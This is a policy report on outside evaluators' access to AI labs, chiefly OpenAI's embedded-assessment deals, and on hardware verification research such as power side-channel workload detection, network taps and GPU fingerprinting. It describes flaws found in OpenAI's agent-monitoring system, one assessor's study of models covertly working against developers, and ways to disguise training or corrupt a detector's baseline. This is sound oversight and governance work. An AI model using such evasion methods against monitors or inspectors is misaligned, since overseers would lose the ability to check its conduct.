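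From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher at OpenAI examining its system for monitoring its own AI agents. The visits gave them access to internal code and documentation and to some technical staff, according to Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has told them that it fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't checked the fixes.

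METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, the researchers pointed out gaps in the transcripts they had received, and they received a more complete set only on the last visit. There was too much material to read in the time they had, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

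In September, after these visits, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and said at the time that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

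OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Transluce are non-profits, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability. The terms in the table come from that announcement (parts of which the newsletter thezvi reproduces), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some details of Apollo Research's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training.

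| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; perhaps a second study, of monitoring | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Using model internals to monitor and debug training |
| People and time | Six people, four months | Not listed | Six weeks from early December | Not listed |
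| Models and checkpoints | Selected public and unreleased models; intermediate checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from the one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only | "Deep access" to internal models |
| Training data and records | Relevant code and data; training results with reasoning and rewards | Transcripts from training and testing; monitoring records | Many transcripts from training and testing; safety documents | Not listed |
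| Staff | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo Research can suggest names | Not listed | Researchers who can provide context | Not listed |
| Compute | What it needs for its own tests | Resources to be agreed | OpenAI pays, and supplies the devices | Not listed; Goodfire brings its own analysis platform |

"Not listed" means only that the published terms don't promise it, so the assessor may still receive it.

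These projects are much larger than the summer visits. Three researchers visiting for six days have at most 18 working days between them, while Apollo Research's team will have about 500. Much of the worrying behaviour also seems to develop during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, so access to checkpoints and training transcripts lets METR and Apollo Research look for problems where they start. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying.

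### The distance from an employee's access

Transluce, one of the four, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". For the other three, critics point to several gaps.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering.

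Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, notes in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, with access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. The newsletter thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

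OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second, deeper assessment in early 2027.

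Bucknall and Trager's principle of minimally sufficient access works for Transluce, which has a defined set of tests to review. It works badly for an evaluator looking for problems the company has missed, because nobody can list in advance the documents that would reveal them.

A promise of "employee-level" access is vague because an accountant and a training engineer at the same company see very different things. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has been cutting the number of its own employees who can see sensitive work, a practice it calls "information tenting". METR's wording is better because it compares the evaluator with an employee who studies similar questions. By that measure, a researcher has considerably less access than her counterparts if she can't read the messages in which they discuss a model's odd behaviour.

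### Observers and exclusivity

In October Reuters reported on negotiations between evaluators and both companies, citing people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

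The companies have a fair case for observers, because software can block a file transfer but it takes a person to notice someone copying a diagram into a notebook. But an observer also sees which questions the evaluators ask and which files they return to, so the company learns in advance where an investigation is heading. Employees are also less likely to speak frankly with a colleague listening. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities while accompanied in the monitoring pilot, which suggests that an escort needn't ruin technical work but is little evidence of how one would affect interviews. A developer could use observers from its security staff, forbid them to pass on the substance of the work and keep them out of interviews.

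The effect of an exclusivity rule depends on whether it binds individuals or whole organisations. METR is assessing OpenAI's models and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. A rule for individuals would require it to use separate teams, while a rule for organisations would make it choose between the companies. The public would also lose comparisons between companies, because an evaluator who has seen two companies' monitoring systems can tell when one is unusually weak.

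OpenAI includes cool-off periods in its protocols. These are reasonable for someone who has just spent months among trade secrets, but they keep scarce staff from working with other developers. If an evaluator with 12 staff placed six with one developer for four months, followed by a six-month cool-off, half its staff would be unavailable to every other developer for ten months. Shorter periods for people who saw only test transcripts, and longer ones for those who read training code, would reduce the time lost.

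### Who controls the report

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two of Reuters' sources said that as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in some of its talks.

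Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. It isn't clear which rule covers Faculty. The distinction is hard to defend if the aim is to protect secrets, since redaction would also protect them in new firms' reports. Approval would let Anthropic stop a report that contained no secrets.

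OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This improves on the monitoring pilot, in which METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report, published only a broad summary, and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined.

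One of the two remaining restrictions that could hide important findings is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The full report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will read it. But outsiders have no other way to learn about those models, whereas anyone can test a released one.

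Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo Research would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule has some merit, because people misremember things in casual conversation. But when no record survives, it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate account out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo Research may then say that OpenAI declined, but readers would have to guess why.

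Companies also want time to fix problems before researchers publish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. Software security researchers have worked this way for decades, usually with a deadline after which they publish regardless. An evaluator should ask for this deadline in the contract, because a developer could otherwise delay publication indefinitely by saying a serious flaw was still unfixed.

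Redaction is hard to do fairly even when everyone is honest. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company considers vital intellectual property can overlap with the information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Details of how a developer trained its model to behave well are one example. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims and have evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Evaluators can then report that a claim failed without revealing the training method behind it, though readers have to trust the evaluators.

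### Money, access and leverage

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends devices and workspace, and the study couldn't happen without this support. Goodfire looks more like a contractor, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still do useful safety research at OpenAI, but its published findings shouldn't count as an independent audit.

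Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood have been unusually open about this. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

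In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Transluce plans to document its conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare the terms a developer gives each of them, and the developer would find it harder to quietly reward agreeable evaluators.

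### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. He described the pledge of employee-like access as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

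According to the newsletter thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. A company can have good grounds for dismissing someone who shares more confidential material with outsiders than it has agreed to, but the public accounts don't establish whether these three did. The three are also not neutral witnesses to OpenAI's motives. Their complaints about the terms are easier to assess, because Transluce's announcement supports the main one.

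The dismissals could damage the assessments, whichever side was right. Employees deciding how much to tell Apollo Research now know that colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and they may fear the same. The evaluators can't remove that fear by themselves, but OpenAI could reduce it by telling staff in writing that answering an assessor's questions truthfully, within the agreed scope, will never count as a breach of confidentiality.

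### Whether a visit is safer than a login

Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluations partly because they lower the risk that someone takes data away. This is true for model weights, but much of the benefit comes from restricting the machine. A remote researcher can't copy the weights out either if their code runs beside the model and can send out only a small amount of data.

Know-how, by contrast, is often better protected when access is remote. Besides the weights, Thiergart and colleagues count research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model among the assets to protect. A remote evaluator sees only what the interface returns. A visitor reads training code, hears engineers explain why an earlier method failed and sees what is on the whiteboards. A remark such as "we fixed it by changing the order of the data" might save a competitor months of work. Egress limits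 don't stop visitors from leaving with what they remember, and the company can't revoke that knowledge as it can a login.

This helps to explain why the negotiations were so difficult. Chosen staff, observers, cool-off periods and redaction are meant to contain know-how and do almost nothing to protect weights. Evaluators say these same terms threaten their independence. Reuters' sources describe a fear of leaks to rivals but cite no case in which an embedded evaluator caused one, so the companies are asking evaluators to accept a definite loss of independence to prevent leaks whose frequency is unknown.

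Visitors take on risks too. Other developers may be reluctant to admit or hire someone who has read a competitor's training code. If a similar technique later appears elsewhere, the visitor may have to show that it didn't come from them. Visitors also lose some control over their own research, because the developer's devices can record every note and query. They can protect themselves by declining briefings they don't need and keeping a list, agreed with the developer, of what they saw. They should also avoid bringing any test questions they plan to reuse.

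The same reasoning suggests splitting a study between remote and on-site work. A team can study remotely whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running the experiments on the developer's machines without learning how the developer trained the model. But someone has to read the logs on site to check whether the developer's monitors were switched on during training. Sending two people for a week to do that would expose far fewer secrets than hosting the whole team for four months.

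## Letting researchers open and instrument the machines

Anyone who relies on a developer's logs or a chip's attestation report has to trust the hardware that produced them. Some safety researchers test whether that trust is justified. They may need hands-on access to do this, which can range from clamping a sensor around a power cable to cutting a chip open.

Much of this work anticipates agreements that might limit how companies and countries use AI hardware. Inspectors would need to find out what a data centre's accelerators were doing without relying on the operator's account.

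### Testing seals and keys

Tamper-evident hardware shows whether someone has opened it, for example through a seal that breaks or a sensor in the casing. A researcher tests it by trying to get in without leaving a sign. A researcher with only remote access can read the alarm log but can't drill into the casing. A technician could drill where the researcher asked, which would work for a fixed series of tests. But an attacker chooses where to drill next after seeing what the first hole exposed.

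In a job notice for TamperSec, Jonathan H says the company's enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. Buyers can't judge that claim until an independent team has tried to break several enclosures.

Some designs destroy the chip when they detect tampering. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes eight tests of this idea at a licensed site, using an old accelerator, the NVIDIA P100. In three of them, the chip survived or the result was unclear. The final arrangement worked in its only published trial, which is thin support for the talk's claim that the method is ready for immediate use.

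Research on attestation and key storage is easier to split between remote and hands-on work. A bare-metal tenant can study the driver and the messages the chips exchange. NVIDIA publishes only part of its design, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) combines experiments with informed guesses about the rest. But to find out whether a chip protects its key from the server's owner, researchers have to attack the hardware, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail. A technician could fit an interposer for a remote team, though the team would need the technician's help whenever the signal was poor.

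### Reading a GPU's work from its power cable

NVIDIA's accelerators report their own power use through software, but an inspector can't rely on those readings because the operator controls the software and could replay old ones while doing something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 accelerator.

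They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen before. Training stands out because the current dips each time the program stops to update the model's weights, which happens regularly.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, the software caught at least 99% of the training after learning from the other disguises. In the fourth, the program trained only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The software caught 48% to 88% of those runs, depending on the model, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

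*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect hidden training without prior examples of it. The operator declares what the accelerator will run, the inspector records its supply current during that work, and the software raises an alarm when later readings look different from that recording. The method caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

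Kimpson also showed how an operator could defeat the method. The software needs about 28 minutes of recordings to set its alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the software completely miss the hardest kind of hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms to warn the inspector, and it still caught undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the fault. An inspector therefore has to be sure that the operator runs no training during the recordings.

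Researchers can do much of this work without touching the machine if the host installs the sensors. Both studies used an H200 hosted by the engineering company Amodo Design. The research placement described in MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* offers an accelerator with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers read both instruments from the notebook program that runs their models. The host doesn't need especially fast equipment, because Gargiulo and Kulp's results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

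A remote researcher can't move a sensor that is in the wrong place. Kimpson's probe missed the current that the card draws through its motherboard slot, and someone would have to change the wiring to measure it.

These results also come from a single accelerator, and Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulation to examine whether an inspector could detect training from a whole facility's power draw. A real test would need a data centre to run known jobs and share its meter readings, which it could do without letting anyone on site.

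*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes identifying an accelerator's workload from its power use as "likely difficult" if a determined state is trying to hide the workload. The 2026 experiments are encouraging, but none of the disguises tested came close to a state's best effort, so the 2025 judgement still stands.

### Tapping the network

An inspector could also monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device gives the inspector a hash of each piece of traffic (a short code that changes if the data changes), while the operator keeps the data itself.

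The inspector can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it by repeating the computation. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

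A technician can install an optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre to a second cable, and a remote researcher can analyse the recorded traffic. Testing whether an operator could smuggle data past the splitter is harder remotely. A sender can hide a message in the polarisation or phase of the light, which ordinary receivers ignore, so the researcher needs optical instruments connected to the fibre. Monitoring with a splitter also relies on someone checking the building for hidden connections.

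*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps deeper inside the machine, on the links between accelerators or between an accelerator and its memory. Stacked memory is in the same package as the accelerator, so tapping it requires a specialist laboratory.

### Chips that can prove or limit their use

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of AI hardware that serve a policy goal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses four of them. A chip might produce trustworthy reports about the models it trains or runs, prove how many other accelerators it is connected to, report its location, or work only with a valid licence.

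Some of these mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers. Remote researchers can write and test the software that checks a chip's reports, but they can't install their own firmware on an accelerator that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a second, secure processor to each accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing the two in one enclosure. All data going to or from the accelerator would pass through the secure processor, which could encrypt it, block it or check it against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes the permanent shutdown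 optional.

A device that can stop an accelerator gives a lot of power to whoever writes its rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device accept a rule change only if an agreed number of parties have signed it. The device might block the accelerator unless its owner installed updates, perhaps every three months, but the owner could always return to a basic set of rules. Petrie and colleagues also want the whole design to be open so that anyone can check it for hidden surveillance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor separate from the enclosure, partly so that different parties can make them.

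In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. A researcher could develop the prototype's rules remotely, but someone has to wire the processor to the accelerator in person, and a proper test of the enclosure would destroy several units.

Other proposals leave existing chips unchanged and secure the building around them:

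- MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines cheap enclosures, sensors, signal jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster.
- *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on guards and inspections to ensure that the equipment is wired correctly, without examining the inside of each chip.
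- Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access records. Aarne says that this still needs technical development and precise standards.

Researchers can't fully test any of these plans through a remote account, because the plans depend on whether a guard or inspector notices an extra cable. A cooperative data centre could test this by hiding a cable for its own inspectors to find.

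### Identifying a chip without a key

Research on verifying a chip's location began with work that anyone could do on rented machines, but the next stage will need much more control over the hardware.

To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance, and several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The owner could move the chip and leave a decoy to reply, so the reply has to prove which chip sent it. Current methods prove this with a secret key stored in the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope and copy it to the decoy.

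One proposal is to identify each chip by tiny differences left by manufacturing. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the number it finds. The order in which the units arrive varies from chip to chip, so the numbers from many rounds form a fingerprint.

An owner could record one fingerprint and send it again later. To prevent this, the server supplies a number called a seed, which determines which parts of the GPU take part and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint. A registration process before sale would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds, and the server would then use a different seed for every check.

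Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They registered eight of every ten runs as fingerprints and tested the other two against them. The closest registered fingerprint came from the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

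This is a promising result, but the task was easier than a real location check. Tee and Happel asked which of 24 known chips was the closest match. A decoy from outside the group would also have a closest match, so the server needs a cut-off that rejects decoys without rejecting the real chip too often. An owner with many chips could also search for two that look alike. There are 276 pairs among 24 chips, but about five billion among 100,000.

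A larger test would need more chips and seeds. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), which used speed differences within GPUs to help websites recognise devices, covered 2,550 devices, according to Bournemouth University's *Researchers use GPU fingerprinting to track users online*. The H200 test would also need to show that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up, restart and move between sites.

The length of each run, about 2.9 seconds, is another problem. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 km further away along an optical fibre without its reply arriving late. Registration would also take nearly 12 hours per chip, because a daily check for five years needs 1,826 seeds, at eight runs per seed.

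Researchers could rent hundreds more chips for the basic accuracy test, and a host's technician could restart them and change the cooling. But a team needs chips that it owns or has permission to damage if it wants to ship them between sites, alter their voltage or study their circuits closely enough to imitate them.

### Where researchers can do this work

Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers free space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. The company has installed one cabinet, with a fibre connection to its own research systems and room for researchers' equipment. Researchers can test power meters, network taps and inspection procedures under realistic conditions. Graduate students and independent researchers may apply, and each participant must publish a paper, report or blog post.

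Lucid Computing is considering adding GPUs but doesn't guarantee any. The site has no NVLink or InfiniBand (a fast network that often connects servers for training), and Lucid Computing warns that it isn't suitable for measuring cluster-scale workloads, such as large training runs. It would still suit testing whether inspectors notice a hidden cable.

For experiments on one accelerator, Amodo Design's Side Channel Cloud provides the sensors that Gargiulo and Kulp used. MATS's *ISL* describes a placement in Washington, D.C., with Intelligence Security Laboratories, a non-profit that Kulp directs. Researchers there can use the platform and have new equipment set up for their projects. CloudLab, run by several American universities, lets remote users control layers of storage and networking that ordinary clouds hide. Researchers would need a separate agreement to open one of its machines.

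University laboratories are another route, particularly for attacks on memory and chips. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built TEE.fail, and the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab is among the affiliations on Cankaya and colleagues' paper. A researcher without the right instruments may do better to join such a group than to ask a data centre for a spare server.

Funding has come from several small sources. The Pivotal Research fellowship supported both the fingerprinting work and Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements, and MATS supported Kimpson. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation paid for the chip-destruction tests. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 flexHEG report.

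None of these programmes advertises that outsiders may open a current 72-accelerator rack or a group of servers joined by a training network. This is a large gap, because the agreements the researchers have in mind would apply to clusters with thousands of accelerators. A cloud provider or AI company could help by lending researchers a newly installed rack for a few weeks before its first customer uses it.

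### Power, cooling and floor space

A university that wants its own testbed has to consider the building as well as the purchase price. The table uses the DGX B300 described earlier and NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from the generation before Vera Rubin. The figures for the rack and the single card are approximate.

| | One card | Eight-accelerator server | Full rack |
|---|---|---|---|
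| Example | H200 NVL | DGX B300 | GB200 NVL72 |
| Power | Up to 0.6 kW, plus the computer that holds it | 14.5 kW | 120 kW |
| Weight | Under 2 kg | 168 kg | 1.4 tonnes |
| Cooling | Fans in a suitable server | Fans, in a room with strong air cooling | Liquid piped to the rack |
| Price | $30,000–40,000 for an H100 | Roughly $500,000 for an H100 server | About $3 million, on 2024 estimates |
| What a university needs | A laboratory with good ventilation | A machine room with extra power and a lift for the server | A specialised data centre |

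The card price comes from SoCal Linux Expo (2026) slides, and the server price is the Chinese offer of 3.4 million yuan mentioned earlier, converted to dollars. A laboratory could build six to eight flexHEG prototypes, at $5,000 each, for the price of one H100, so the prototypes are better suited to destructive tests.

Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *SIO CoLo Facility* describes a university machine room with 60 racks and about 6 kW of power for each. A single card would fit easily within that limit. A B300 server would need more than two racks' worth of power, and a GB200 rack would need 20 racks' worth, a third of the room's supply. The university would also have to pipe coolant to the GB200 rack and check that the floor can bear its weight, about two tonnes per square metre.

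Universities can rent space instead. SDSC charges customers from outside the University of California $841 a month for a rack and $186 a month for extra security, or about $3,080 for three months. A B300 server would need special power and cooling arrangements there, as at most universities. Colovore advertises liquid-cooled cabinets in the San Francisco Bay Area with capacities from 17 kW to more than 200 kW. Such a commercial site could house a full rack, but the researchers would need permission to bring in tools and open it.

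### Preparing a machine for opening

The host should first take the machine out of service and move it to a room with no customer equipment, which keeps researchers with tools away from other people's servers. Data centres often have strict entry rules. University of Colorado Boulder's *Data Center Colocation*, for instance, limits entry to people with express authorisation. The machine also needs its own electrical circuit, so that a short circuit affects nobody else, and should have no connection to the host's main or management networks.

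Staff then replace the disks with blank ones and remove every customer file, password and encryption key. They can't remove the attestation key inside the chip, and if the researchers extract it, someone could misuse it, as in TEE.fail. So before work starts, the host should ask everyone who accepts attestation reports from that machine to stop, and ask the manufacturer to revoke the key.

A custody record shows who has had the machine and what they did to it. Staff photograph both sides of every accessible board, list the serial numbers and save copies of the firmware where they can. They then record each change and each time a part leaves the room. If a researcher sends a $35,000 card to another laboratory for imaging, the record helps the host confirm that the same card comes back. It also protects the researcher from blame for a fault that was already there.

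The researcher gives the host a list of planned changes, and they decide together which ones need supervision. Someone who understands the hardware should watch any work on live power supplies, coolant pipes or memory connections. A security guard might notice a missing card but probably couldn't tell an agreed sensor from an unexpected one. The host can supervise the installation of a clamp around an insulated cable, then leave the researcher to take readings.

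After the project, staff compare the boards with the photographs, reinstall the firmware and test the machine under load. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* promotes the company's software for checking firmware and cites US government guidance on cleaning machines between users. Software checks are useful but may never detect a small device that silently copies signals. X-rays can reveal some hidden parts, but no inspection can prove that a machine is clean.

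The host should decide whether to restore or retire the machine based on how much someone could have changed it. If the researcher only clamped a sensor around a cable under supervision, the host can return the machine to service after an inspection. If someone fitted an interposer or replaced memory, the host should replace the affected parts and keep the machine away from confidential work. If someone soldered the machine or had unsupervised access to it for weeks, it should never hold customer data again. The host can keep it as a permanent testbed so that the next team doesn't need a new one. If the host sells it, the buyer should receive the custody record.

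Opening a machine may end its warranty or support contract, and a host that leases its servers may have no right to modify them. The simplest solution is to use hardware whose warranty has expired. Otherwise, the host should ask the manufacturer how the work would affect coverage and get the answer in writing. The access agreement should state what each part is worth, who pays if it breaks, and what damage the experiment is expected to cause.

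### Reporting a hardware flaw

Manufacturers can often fix software with an update, but they may be unable to repair a chip they have already sold, so the host and the researchers should agree before the work starts who will hear about a flaw and when. The manufacturer needs to hear first, and the host should hear at the same time if it uses the same hardware elsewhere. If the work involves closed firmware, the licence limits described earlier also apply.

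Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but hardware flaws can need longer. After researchers reported the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre in 2017, the industry kept them secret for about seven months while companies prepared software defences. The agreement should still set a publication deadline, as an embedded evaluator's contract should.

A manufacturer may also reply, as Intel and AMD did after TEE.fail, that it never promised to stop physical attacks. Waiting for a repair would then be pointless, though the researchers should still give owners time to move sensitive work. The host may ask for a delay to protect its own machines, but it shouldn't have the power to stop the researchers from publishing their findings, which should never include an extracted key.

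### Whether the findings help attackers

The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when the chip is already in wide use and the flaw has no fix. Owners can't quickly replace thousands of accelerators at $30,000 or more each. A detailed guide to an attack could help criminals who would never have discovered the attack themselves, and the guide would remain useful until the chips were retired.

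But secrecy does little against the states that location checks and training limits are supposed to constrain, because they can pay for their own laboratories and have every reason to hide the flaws they find. If outside researchers can't test the protections, governments might sign an agreement that relies on one that a signatory has already broken. Kimpson's corrupted monitor shows how easily such a break could go unnoticed.

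How much researchers should publish about an attack depends on whether anyone relies on the hardware yet. Researchers who break a flexHEG prototype should publish nearly everything, because few people could misuse the result and the designers can still change the design. If the chips are already in service, researchers should quickly tell owners which protection has failed, but withhold the details of how to carry out the attack until owners have had time to respond. Most hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI are still proposals or prototypes, so hosts can let researchers attack them now at little risk.
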